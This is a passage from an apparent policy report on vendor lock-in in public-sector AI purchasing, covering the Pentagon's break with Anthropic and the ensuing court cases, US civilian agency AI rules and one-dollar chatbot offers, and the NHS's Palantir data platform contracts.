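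In principle, both sides can be right, since the government can decide military policy while a company decides what it will sell. Their claims conflict when the government can't easily switch suppliers, because a refusal to sell then works like a veto. If the Pentagon could have replaced Claude in a week, Anthropic's red lines would have been a minor inconvenience. They were harder to tolerate once Claude was part of the software commanders were using in a war.

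A usage policy is also a weak way to protect the public, because a company can negotiate it away in private and it doesn't bind competitors. But a promise to follow the law doesn't replace it. The June 2026 presidential memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The quoted ban does not cover Amodei's concern, which was surveillance that is lawful only because the law is older than the technology. Congress could close that gap by passing a law that applies to every supplier.

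The same memorandum makes it riskier for other companies to insist on their own limits, because it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
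| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement statute (section 3252 of title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the bans | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: found the government's actions unlawful | September 25: upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system. She also noted in her order that the Pentagon had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before it called the company a threat.

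The government first warned that Anthropic might have a "backdoor" into deployed models, but its lawyers later dropped that claim. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

That argument depends on how good the Pentagon's tests are. The Pentagon doesn't have to trust the supplier if testers can detect a deliberately altered model. Otherwise, it has the same problem with OpenAI, Google and xAI, unless it has some reason to trust them more. Lin noted that the record did not explain why the existing tests would not be enough. The government answered that Anthropic's conduct during the dispute had made it less trustworthy.

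The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The two courts also disagreed about the motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, a view summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

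On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

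The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 act, even though Lin ruled against the other designation.

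This litigation did not concern whether the Pentagon could change suppliers. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor, and her March order let it move to other models. The department could also have terminated the contract in the ordinary way. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that it used a rarely invoked statute instead of normal procurement channels.

The Pentagon may have labeled Anthropic a security threat, rather than just ending the July 2025 agreement, because the military also used Claude in products it bought from other companies. Ending the agreement would have left Claude in those products, whereas the designation also affected the companies that sold them. But the Pentagon could also have asked those companies to change models without designating Anthropic a threat.

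The status of the July agreement is unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly, while the Pentagon took more than six months under the same political instruction. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week.

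This resembles Greenstein's comparison of IBM customers, because the customers share a supplier but differ in how hard it is for them to leave. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems and used it in combat, while many civilian employees probably used it mainly as a chatbot. Other differences could matter, such as the extra approvals that classified networks require or officials' reluctance to change software during a war.

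The military kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran, through the Maven Smart System, while it waited for a replacement, according to sources who spoke to the Washington Post and are cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Pentagon's Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

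Circlo gives the most detailed account of the disruption that month. Some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel to analyze large datasets that Claude had handled. Software developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of the Maven platform and had to rebuild some of its software with other AI tools. Some contractors were "slow-rolling" the change and kept using Claude to develop workflows before the deadline.

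Contractors also had to work out what counted as removal. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance for products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. Disconnecting a model from a program is fairly easy, but finding and replacing all the code the model had helped write is much harder.

Users also had to relearn their work. According to Scientific American, people who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies how people come to rely too much on machines, told the magazine that the risk of overreliance might rise slightly at first, because users would look for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The burden of relearning does not appear in any contract, and it is greatest for the people who were most skilled with the old model.

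Offices that did not yet depend on Claude could easily stop using it. By March 20 the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Marines had only a limited rollout of Maven at the time.

On September 10, Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier.

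If the 180 days ran from March 5, the deadline was September 1, so the Pentagon missed it by at least nine days and expected to miss it by about a month. But the March injunction had changed the legal position by blocking part of the government's action. Michael had an interest in making the change look successful, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10 percent could be minor or could include the hardest systems to change.

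Accounts differ on how complete the change is. In late October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that it was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the two news reports they link to for the second claim date from March, so they are weak evidence about October. The Pentagon's claim of rapid progress is more recent but harder to check.

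It is also unclear whether the replacements are better. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. Neither remark is a substitute for a test in which the same people do the same military tasks with each model.

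The Pentagon was not locked in to Claude by the definition used here, because it was able to leave. But it left during a public dispute, under a direct order from the president that ruled out staying. Under normal conditions, an office might well decide that a slightly better model was not worth the switching costs. The Pentagon has not published the cost of the switch.

### Did having several suppliers help?

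The Pentagon had signed agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors seven months before the break, which gave it an alternative on paper. Hegseth cited those vendors when he gave his ultimatum. By Cabral and Greenstein's reasoning, a believable threat to switch should have given the Pentagon bargaining power. The threat was real, but it didn't produce an agreement, because Anthropic was willing to lose the business.

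The other agreements probably shortened the search for a replacement, because the Pentagon already knew the companies and had a contract with each. But the agreement with Google did not put Gemini inside Maven, and the one with OpenAI did not give analysts a tested workflow on a classified network. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He said this was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model could have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with a worse product.

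A second supplier makes it easier to leave the first mainly when its product is already approved, connected and in regular use. The Army kept two teams working on its battlefield network in this way until June 2026. The Pentagon, by contrast, had several AI suppliers under contract but only one in service on its classified systems. Keeping a spare model ready costs money, because someone has to test each new version, maintain the connections and give users enough practice with it.

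Maven's design may have made Claude easier to replace than the number of agreements did. Users reached Claude through Palantir, so Palantir could change the model once for many commands, and each command didn't have to find its own replacement. This also gives the commands another reason to stay with Palantir.

The Pentagon now wants several models in service at once. If it keeps them all connected and tested, replacing one should take less time next time. It could also compare their safety on real work and drop a model that performs badly. But the January strategy requires the same "any lawful use" term from every supplier, so the contractual limits would be the same whichever model the Pentagon chose.

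That term leaves the department free to restrict its own use of AI, so it does not lock the Pentagon in to a permissive standard. A future secretary could ban the uses Anthropic objected to by issuing a directive, without renegotiating any contract, and a later secretary could remove the ban just as easily.

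## US civilian agencies: pilots, existing contracts and one-dollar offers

Civilian agencies must follow government-wide AI rules whatever their contracts require. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued one memo on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. The memos exclude national security systems, so they apply to a program that helps decide disability claims but not to a targeting platform such as Maven.

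### Rules for using AI

The memo on use, known as M-25-21, is strictest about high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these systems, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set seven minimum practices. An agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
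- complete an impact assessment before deployment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

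Agencies must presume that some uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits and detecting benefits fraud. An official who disagrees in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An agency that can't see a model's code or data still has to test it, for example by asking it questions and checking the answers.

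Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the seven practices. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they meet four conditions:

- the pilot is "of limited scale and duration";
- the chief AI officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
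- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification.

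Qualifying as a pilot is much easier than getting a waiver. For a pilot, the chief AI officer does not have to find that the usual practices would cause harm, and the agency does not have to publish the certification. Vought also set no limit on how long a pilot can last or how many users it can have.

### Rules for buying AI

The memo on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to limit lock-in by including contract terms that keep the cost of changing vendors from becoming prohibitive. The terms can cover the portability of data and models, the transfer of knowledge from the vendor, clear prices and licenses, and rights to any code or models the vendor produces under the contract. For a chatbot, portability might mean that an agency could move its saved instructions and documents to a rival's product in a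 usable format.

Contracts must also bar the vendor from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without explicit consent. The agency must be able to test the system regularly on its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Otherwise, the vendor could tune a model to do well on the test but not on the agency's work.

An agency must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before it chooses a vendor, and it must have a security authorization before it deploys the system. The memo does not cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

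### A benefits tool from pilot to national use

Suppose a civilian agency wants a program that reads disability claims and recommends whether to approve them. One office tries it free for three months, and the agency then buys it for every office.

| Date | Event | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The office starts the pilot | By this date: security authorization and the chief AI officer's certification. During the pilot: a chance for claimants to opt out when possible, and the seven practices where practicable |
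| April 1 | The agency invites bids for a national system | Lock-in protections in the request, and notice when practicable that the use is high-impact |
| May 17 | The agency signs the contract | By this date: tests of the proposed products as far as practicable. In the contract: terms on data rights, lock-in, privacy and continued testing |
| June 1 | Every office starts using the program | By this date: the compulsory test and impact assessment. From this date: the other five practices |

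The office can therefore use the program on real claims from March 1, before anyone has shown that its recommendations are sound. A claimant might lose benefits mainly because of an untested recommendation, though they would keep any appeal rights the benefits program already provides.

The exemption is reasonable because an agency can't fully learn how a program works in an office without trying it there. But the office could first run it on old claims, or have staff decide each new claim before they see the program's recommendation. Either would test the program's accuracy without putting anyone's benefits at risk.

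The agency also has until June 1, two weeks after it signs the contract, to finish the compulsory test. If it did little testing before the award, it could discover a serious flaw after committing money and starting to train thousands of people.

The dates are less clear if the pilot grows gradually. If nine more offices join on May 1, the chief AI officer has to decide whether the pilot's scale is still "limited". An agency that keeps adding offices could postpone the full requirements while its staff come to rely on the program.

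The agency could also expand the program by ordering it on an existing contract. The purchasing rules cover contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and older contracts that agencies extend after that date. An order on an older contract might therefore lack the new lock-in terms until the agency next extends that contract. The June 1 duties would apply however the agency bought the program, because they depend on how the agency uses it.

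### GAO's review of 13 purchases

The best official evidence on how agencies have bought AI covers purchases made before these rules. In the April 2026 review that also covered Maven, GAO examined 13 acquisitions at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. It analyzed 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the acquisitions for variety, so the findings cannot be generalized to all federal AI purchases.

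The choice of procurement route most clearly limited testing at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, which wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials decided they could not meet key deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one. This restricted the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to test further after the award to improve the planning features.

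Another FEMA program assessed damage from aerial images, but the agency had not obtained the right to share the results with state and federal partners, who could have used them in disaster recovery. Staff also found that the model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues elsewhere, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. In February 2026, Homeland Security officials reported that FEMA had retired both programs.

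GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO noted that agencies can get new features faster this way, but that without contract terms for AI, they may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding AI features. However, the memo may not cover such a purchase if the software is a common commercial product with embedded AI.

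VA tried a program that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It considered products already available through GSA, then awarded a new contract to a single vendor. In January 2023 VA retired the program before it entered production, because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials didn't record what they had learned, even though VA has other AI projects for suicide prevention.

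Vendors offered the Army targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licenses alone would have cost more than $500 million a year, so the Army rejected the proposal before it could become dependent on the software and began looking for cheaper licensing models.

VA and the Army could drop the products fairly easily because nobody yet relied on them for daily work. VA's single-vendor contract did not lock it in, and FEMA eventually gave up a program whose contract had poor terms for AI. These cases can't show whether the 2025 rules work, because the agencies signed the contracts before the rules existed. GAO concluded that it was too soon to say which purchasing approaches work best.

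### One-dollar chatbots

Senior VA leaders told the auditors that ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award. GSA launched its OneGov program in April 2025 to offer agencies a faster route. GSA negotiates government-wide terms directly with software makers, and agencies can then order through GSA's existing contracts.

In August 2025 the program added three AI products for $1 or less. On August 6, GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced two versions of Claude for $1, open to all three branches of government. Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* reported a similar offer for Gemini at $0.47 per agency, which followed an earlier 71 percent discount on Google's office software.

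Descriptions of the Claude offer vary. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user. At that price, a department with 50,000 users would still pay only $50,000.

GSA mainly argues that these offers let agencies try new technology before committing to a long acquisition. It also says that resellers used to negotiate with each agency separately, which led to duplicate purchases and inconsistent terms and weakened the government's bargaining power. An agency could compare the three rivals on offer at almost no cost. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that some agencies used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, and that a NASA procurement official called OneGov "tremendous" for proving value.

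GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion of OneGov's reported $1.68 billion in savings. It does not explain the calculation in its press release. If the figure compares the nominal prices with list prices, it overstates the savings, because agencies would have bought far fewer licenses at full price.

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where employees of different agencies can use chatbots from several companies. Officials told GAO that they repeatedly run the same performance tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They planned to complete reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. GSA chose to pay for usage instead of buying a license for every employee because it expected most to use the platform only lightly.

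USAi could reduce dependence on any one AI company. Employees can keep a familiar interface when GSA changes the model behind it, much as Maven users kept the platform when Palantir replaced Claude. But agencies would then depend on GSA's platform, which was no longer free by October 2026. USAi also does little to help employees who work directly in ChatGPT and have saved months of material there.

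### The case against cheap entry prices

A token price can make a purchase look less important than it is. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist and associate dean at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the real burdens come later, through operating expenses, dependence and a weaker bargaining position. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her as saying, "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

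Tillipman thinks the main danger is habit rather than technical barriers. As an example, she said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects saved in it. An agency may have thousands of employees in that position.

Portability terms could make such projects easier to move, but GSA announced the first offers several weeks before the M-25-22 requirements took effect. Its later press release on the OpenAI renewal mentions discounts, training and protections for government data, but not a right to move saved work to another company's product.

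The discounts also fit poorly with M-25-22, in which Vought suggested that agencies favor vendors with uniform public prices and without exclusive discounts or minimum spending requirements that push agencies to concentrate their spending. OneGov's prices were exceptional, but GSA offered three rival products, which made it less likely that every agency would end up with the same one.

As in Farrell and Klemperer's model, a low opening price can be fair to the buyer even if the price rises later. The important questions are how much it rises and whether the agency can still leave.

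### What happened when the offers ended

All three offers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Seven weeks earlier, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase" but that some companies had already agreed to extensions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the first offer | None | To October 31, 2026 | To November 15, 2026, then to February 28, 2027 |
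| New price | 50 percent off usage | 40 percent off usage | None announced |
| Minimum purchase | None | None | None announced |

OpenAI's new agreement started on October 1 and lasts 27 months. Agencies now pay half the usual rate for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the company also waived its monthly fee of $15 per user and opened the offer to state and local governments.

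Anthropic moved to a similar system and now takes 40 percent off the price of tokens, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Google kept its price of $0.47 per agency but left agencies uncertain for longer. Its first extension expired on Sunday, November 15, and GSA's website did not show another until Tuesday, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). A reseller had earlier told customers on its web page that they would have to renew at a per-user price.

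Nobody has published what agencies now pay in total, so the size of the increase at renewal is unknown, but it could be large. An agency with 10,000 employees who each use $20 worth of tokens a month at list prices would pay $1.2 million a year, after a 50 percent discount, for a service that had cost it $1.

The bill would also be hard to predict. If 500 of those employees began using $1,000 worth of tokens a month, perhaps to write software, the agency's costs would rise by almost $3 million a year. The research firm Forrester has warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The GSA buying guide advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption regularly.

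Still, the renewals were less one-sided than Tillipman had predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices but offered substantial discounts without requiring a minimum purchase, and Google has so far kept its original price. Competition among the three companies may have helped, although each may also have wanted more government users before charging more.

An agency that pays only for usage can move half of its work to a rival without breaking a contract. The Pentagon found that switching is quick only if the rival's product is already approved and in use. The free trials could have prepared agencies to switch, but only if they tried more than one product.

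In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said he expected companies to base renewal prices on usage during the trial. An agency can use its usage records to avoid paying for idle accounts, but the records may also show the supplier which offices would struggle most without its product.

### GSA's AI clause

While these offers were expiring, GSA was writing a standard contract clause for AI and put drafts out for two rounds of public comment. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026 companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections. They worried that the draft might exclude open-source AI, and they disliked its requirements on "unbiased AI principles", which came from the White House's neutrality rules. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

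GSA issued a revised version around the end of September as a "deviation", which let contracting officers use it before the formal rulemaking was complete. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and the rulemaking is still under way.

The new version drops most references to unbiased AI principles, although the government can still ask for related documents and test methods. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know what that phrase meant.

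The clause also clarifies which information about the government's use of AI a company must protect. Tillipman had proposed asking whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that GSA's definition is nearly the same. The third question would cover a tax auditor's questions, for example, because thousands of them together could show which deductions an agency is investigating, even though any one may reveal little.

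These protections could also help rivals compete at renewal, because a company that could freely study how an agency's employees use its model could improve the product for that agency in ways a rival could not easily match. But limits on this data may make the product less useful, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

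### How far agencies had come to rely on the tools

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access to them. That number includes people who may never have opened the tools. OpenAI said it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. Neither figure measures how much work depends on the tools.

More direct evidence comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, 12 days before the $1 offer was due to end, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a sole-source award. It said it needed Claude for chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis while it prepared a competition, and that only Anthropic could provide "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

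Tillipman, quoted in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), said the notice seemed to admit dependence. She questioned whether only Claude could provide such general services, and summed up the reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going".

Her criticism of the justification is persuasive. HHS noted that Claude is Anthropic's proprietary model family, but every commercial model belongs to some company. If an agency defines its need as keeping the product it already has, the current supplier is always the only possible source.

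The award may still have made sense as a short-term measure. HHS described it as limited, and ending the service abruptly would have disrupted work across the department. HHS also published the notice eight days before GSA announced Anthropic's new discount. It is unclear whether HHS still needed a separate award after that announcement.

HHS also appears able to change models. After President Trump's February order against Anthropic, the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. HHS may therefore have been unwilling, rather than unable, to switch again.

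HHS's planned competition should show more clearly how dependent the department has become. It intends to sign agreements with several AI companies, and its offices could then order under them. It would help to know whether the offices try the other models on their own work first, and what it would cost them to switch. Those facts would reveal more than repeat orders for Claude, which, like the mainframe records, won't prove lock-in by themselves.

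## The NHS data platform: from a one-pound trial to a seven-year contract

England's National Health Service (NHS) also hired a supplier at a nominal price, and it has since held the kind of competition that HHS is still planning. In March 2020 NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally, hired Palantir for £1 to help combine data on the coronavirus pandemic using Foundry, Palantir's commercial platform for linking and analyzing data. In November 2023 a consortium led by Palantir won the contract for the NHS's Federated Data Platform (FDP), worth up to £330 million over seven years.

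The FDP runs on top of a hospital's existing systems and links their data, so staff can see waiting lists, free beds and operating room schedules together. Each NHS trust, an organization that runs one or more hospitals, has its own version and controls the data in it. The platform also includes AI tools. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament that these come through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

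### Five contracts before the competition

Contract notices and official statements give these figures:

| Period | Legal route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | Order from a government catalogue | £1 |
| June to December 2020 | Order from the same catalogue | Up to £1.5 million |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | New order from the same catalogue | Up to £23.5 million |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension | £11.5 million |
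| June 2023 to June 2024 | New order under a framework agreement | £24.9 million |
| November 2023 to February 2027 | Competition (the FDP contract) | £182.2 million, forecast to reach £330 million if extended |

Tech Monitor reports that NHS England's £1 contract in March 2020 was an order under G-Cloud 11, a catalogue of cloud services whose suppliers had already accepted the government's standard terms. The closest US equivalent is an order on an existing contract. NHS England did not rely on the emergency exception in UK law, which allowed a direct award (a contract without competition) when an unforeseeable emergency left no time for competition.

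When the first trial ended, NHS England paid for a second. In its entry on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's public register, it promised "a full procurement" for long-term support. Six months later, NHS England (2020) signed a two-year deal for up to £23.5 million. Legally, this was a new G-Cloud order, though news reports often call it an extension. Digital Health's *NHS seeks supplier to continue Palantir’s work on Covid-19 data store* reports that NHS England drew up a shortlist of suppliers first. NHS England did therefore consider alternatives, but G-Cloud did not require it to publish a tender.

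The main extension came in December 2022, when the competition for the Federated Data Platform (FDP) was running late. The rules let a public body buy more from its existing supplier if switching would be technically or economically impractical and would cause "significant inconvenience" or duplicate costs. NHS England (2023) used much the same language in its notice. The extra spending could not exceed half the original contract's value, and the £11.5 million extension came to 49 percent. The department later confirmed that NHS England had considered no other supplier.

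This rule is close to the US exception for a single responsible source. One reason NHS England gave in the extension agreement for keeping Palantir was that it was "the only provider of the software platform" already in use. HHS used similar reasoning about Claude. But NHS England also had a practical argument, because replacing Palantir lawfully for six months would have meant running two procurements for the same service at once.

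The fifth contract, in June 2023, paid Palantir to keep its pandemic-era products running and help move them to whichever company won the FDP. The five contracts had a combined maximum value of about £61.4 million.

### Whether the trial helped Palantir win

NHS England opened the FDP competition in January 2023 using competitive dialogue, a procedure in which a buyer discusses its needs with qualified companies before inviting final bids. It received seven tenders and gave quality 60 percent of the marks, price 30 percent and social value 10 percent, according to its *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023).

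Palantir had several advantages by then, and the clearest was that the NHS was already using its Foundry software. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *NHS Federated Data Platform*, the health minister Markham (2023) wrote that 36 trusts were taking part in pilots of Foundry, which he called "a test bed" that would "help to shape the thinking behind the procurement". The new platform also had to replace what Foundry already did, such as managing vaccinations and stocks of protective equipment, according to the government's later financial assessment of the platform, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Programme* (2025). Palantir could therefore demonstrate a working version of part of what the NHS wanted, while a rival with no comparable system had to describe one. Because price counted for only half as much as quality, a rival could not easily make up for that by charging less.

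Palantir also knew the customer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the company had been courting NHS leaders before the pandemic. After a dinner hosted by Palantir, NHS England's chair invited it to suggest ways to "structure and curate our data". By mid-2022, Palantir had also hired two senior NHS data and AI officials. The £1 trial strengthened an existing relationship, so it can't account for all of Palantir's advantage.

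NHS England says the process was fair. Its *Contract explainer* points out that any eligible supplier could respond and that many people assessed the bids against clear criteria. Markham said the NHS would move the pilots' functions to the new platform whoever won. The transition contract supports him, because under it the NHS had already arranged to pay for help with leaving Foundry. If the assessors did not add that cost to rivals' bids, they in effect ignored part of the switching cost, and doing so helps challengers, according to Cabral and Greenstein's analysis.

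Palantir's pilots also had mixed results. Eleven trusts had paused theirs or never started. Most gave routine reasons such as strikes or staff shortages, but East Sussex declined because its existing system could already do the work, and a specialist heart hospital in Liverpool found that the product did not suit its needs.

Good Law Project, a campaign group, raised another concern about fairness. Its *NHS signed Palantir contract* (2024) reported that NHS England kept negotiating with Palantir after awarding it the contract. That would matter more if the two sides changed terms that had affected the ranking of the bids than if they were settling details.

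Assessors can follow a fair procedure, applying the same criteria to everyone, and still favor an incumbent that has had three years to learn what the buyer likes. This advantage probably helped Palantir, but whether it decided the result is unknown. The award notice does not name the losing bidders or give anyone's scores. The contract drew seven tenders, so the trial had not scared off competitors, even though Palantir was widely expected to win (Digital Health, 2023).

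### Privacy reviews and legal challenges

NHS England seems to have written its privacy assessment for the pandemic data store after hiring Palantir. A passage quoted by Tech Monitor describes Palantir as already "engaged under contract" but uses the future tense for its access to the data. The company would see only data that the NHS had aggregated or stripped of identifying details. So the assessment may have come before Palantir saw the data, but it probably came too late to influence the choice of supplier.

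NHS England also gave the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, incorrect information about who could use the newer platform, the FDP. A health minister apologized in June 2026 and called the mistake a documentation error that had not affected the safeguards, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026).

Legal pressure did more to inform the public about the contracts than to change who held them. The government published the £1 agreement in June 2020 after the news site openDemocracy and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, threatened to go to court. Faculty, a British AI company working on the same project, had its contract amended so that it would not profit from software developed during the work. openDemocracy took legal action in February 2021 over Palantir's role beyond the pandemic, but the £23.5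 million contract ran its full two years. Opponents also threatened a judicial review of the FDP procurement, which NHS England had already delayed twice amid concerns about privacy and competition.

The ownership terms did improve. The £1 contract gave the NHS a free license to use what the project produced, while the FDP contract gives it ownership of what it commissions. Public criticism may have contributed, but NHS England also had more time to negotiate in 2023 than at the start of the pandemic.

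### Use and benefits

By June 2026, 170 trusts had signed up, 139 were using the platform and 137 of those reported benefits, according to Digital Health's *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review*. Medact, a health campaign group that opposes the contract, notes in its *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026) that trusts could decline to use the platform.

But trusts had a financial reason to accept the platform. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* explains that NHS England has paid for licenses for every hospital trust for seven years and asked each one how it will use them. A trust that prefers a rival has to pay for it itself, while Palantir's Foundry is free to the trust, much as one-dollar chatbots are nearly free to US agencies. High uptake is therefore weak evidence that trusts would choose Foundry if they had to pay for it.

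The evidence of benefits is also weak so far. The government's financial assessment forecast about £780 million in benefits over seven years, or £4.92 for every £1 spent. About £305 million of the benefits would be cash savings, and the rest would be staff time, other efficiencies and benefits to society. The responsible official approved this assessment in May 2024, six months after the award, although earlier versions date from 2023.

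In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy research group, called bringing the data together a good direction but said nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform. Hospitals were adopting other digital tools at the same time. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the same hearing that the least digitally advanced organizations benefited most. He also warned that shorter waiting lists can mislead, because software can quickly remove people who have died or already been treated, but the patients who remain may not be seen any sooner. Hennessy isn't neutral, since Greater Manchester built its own platform, but his point about waiting lists is sound.

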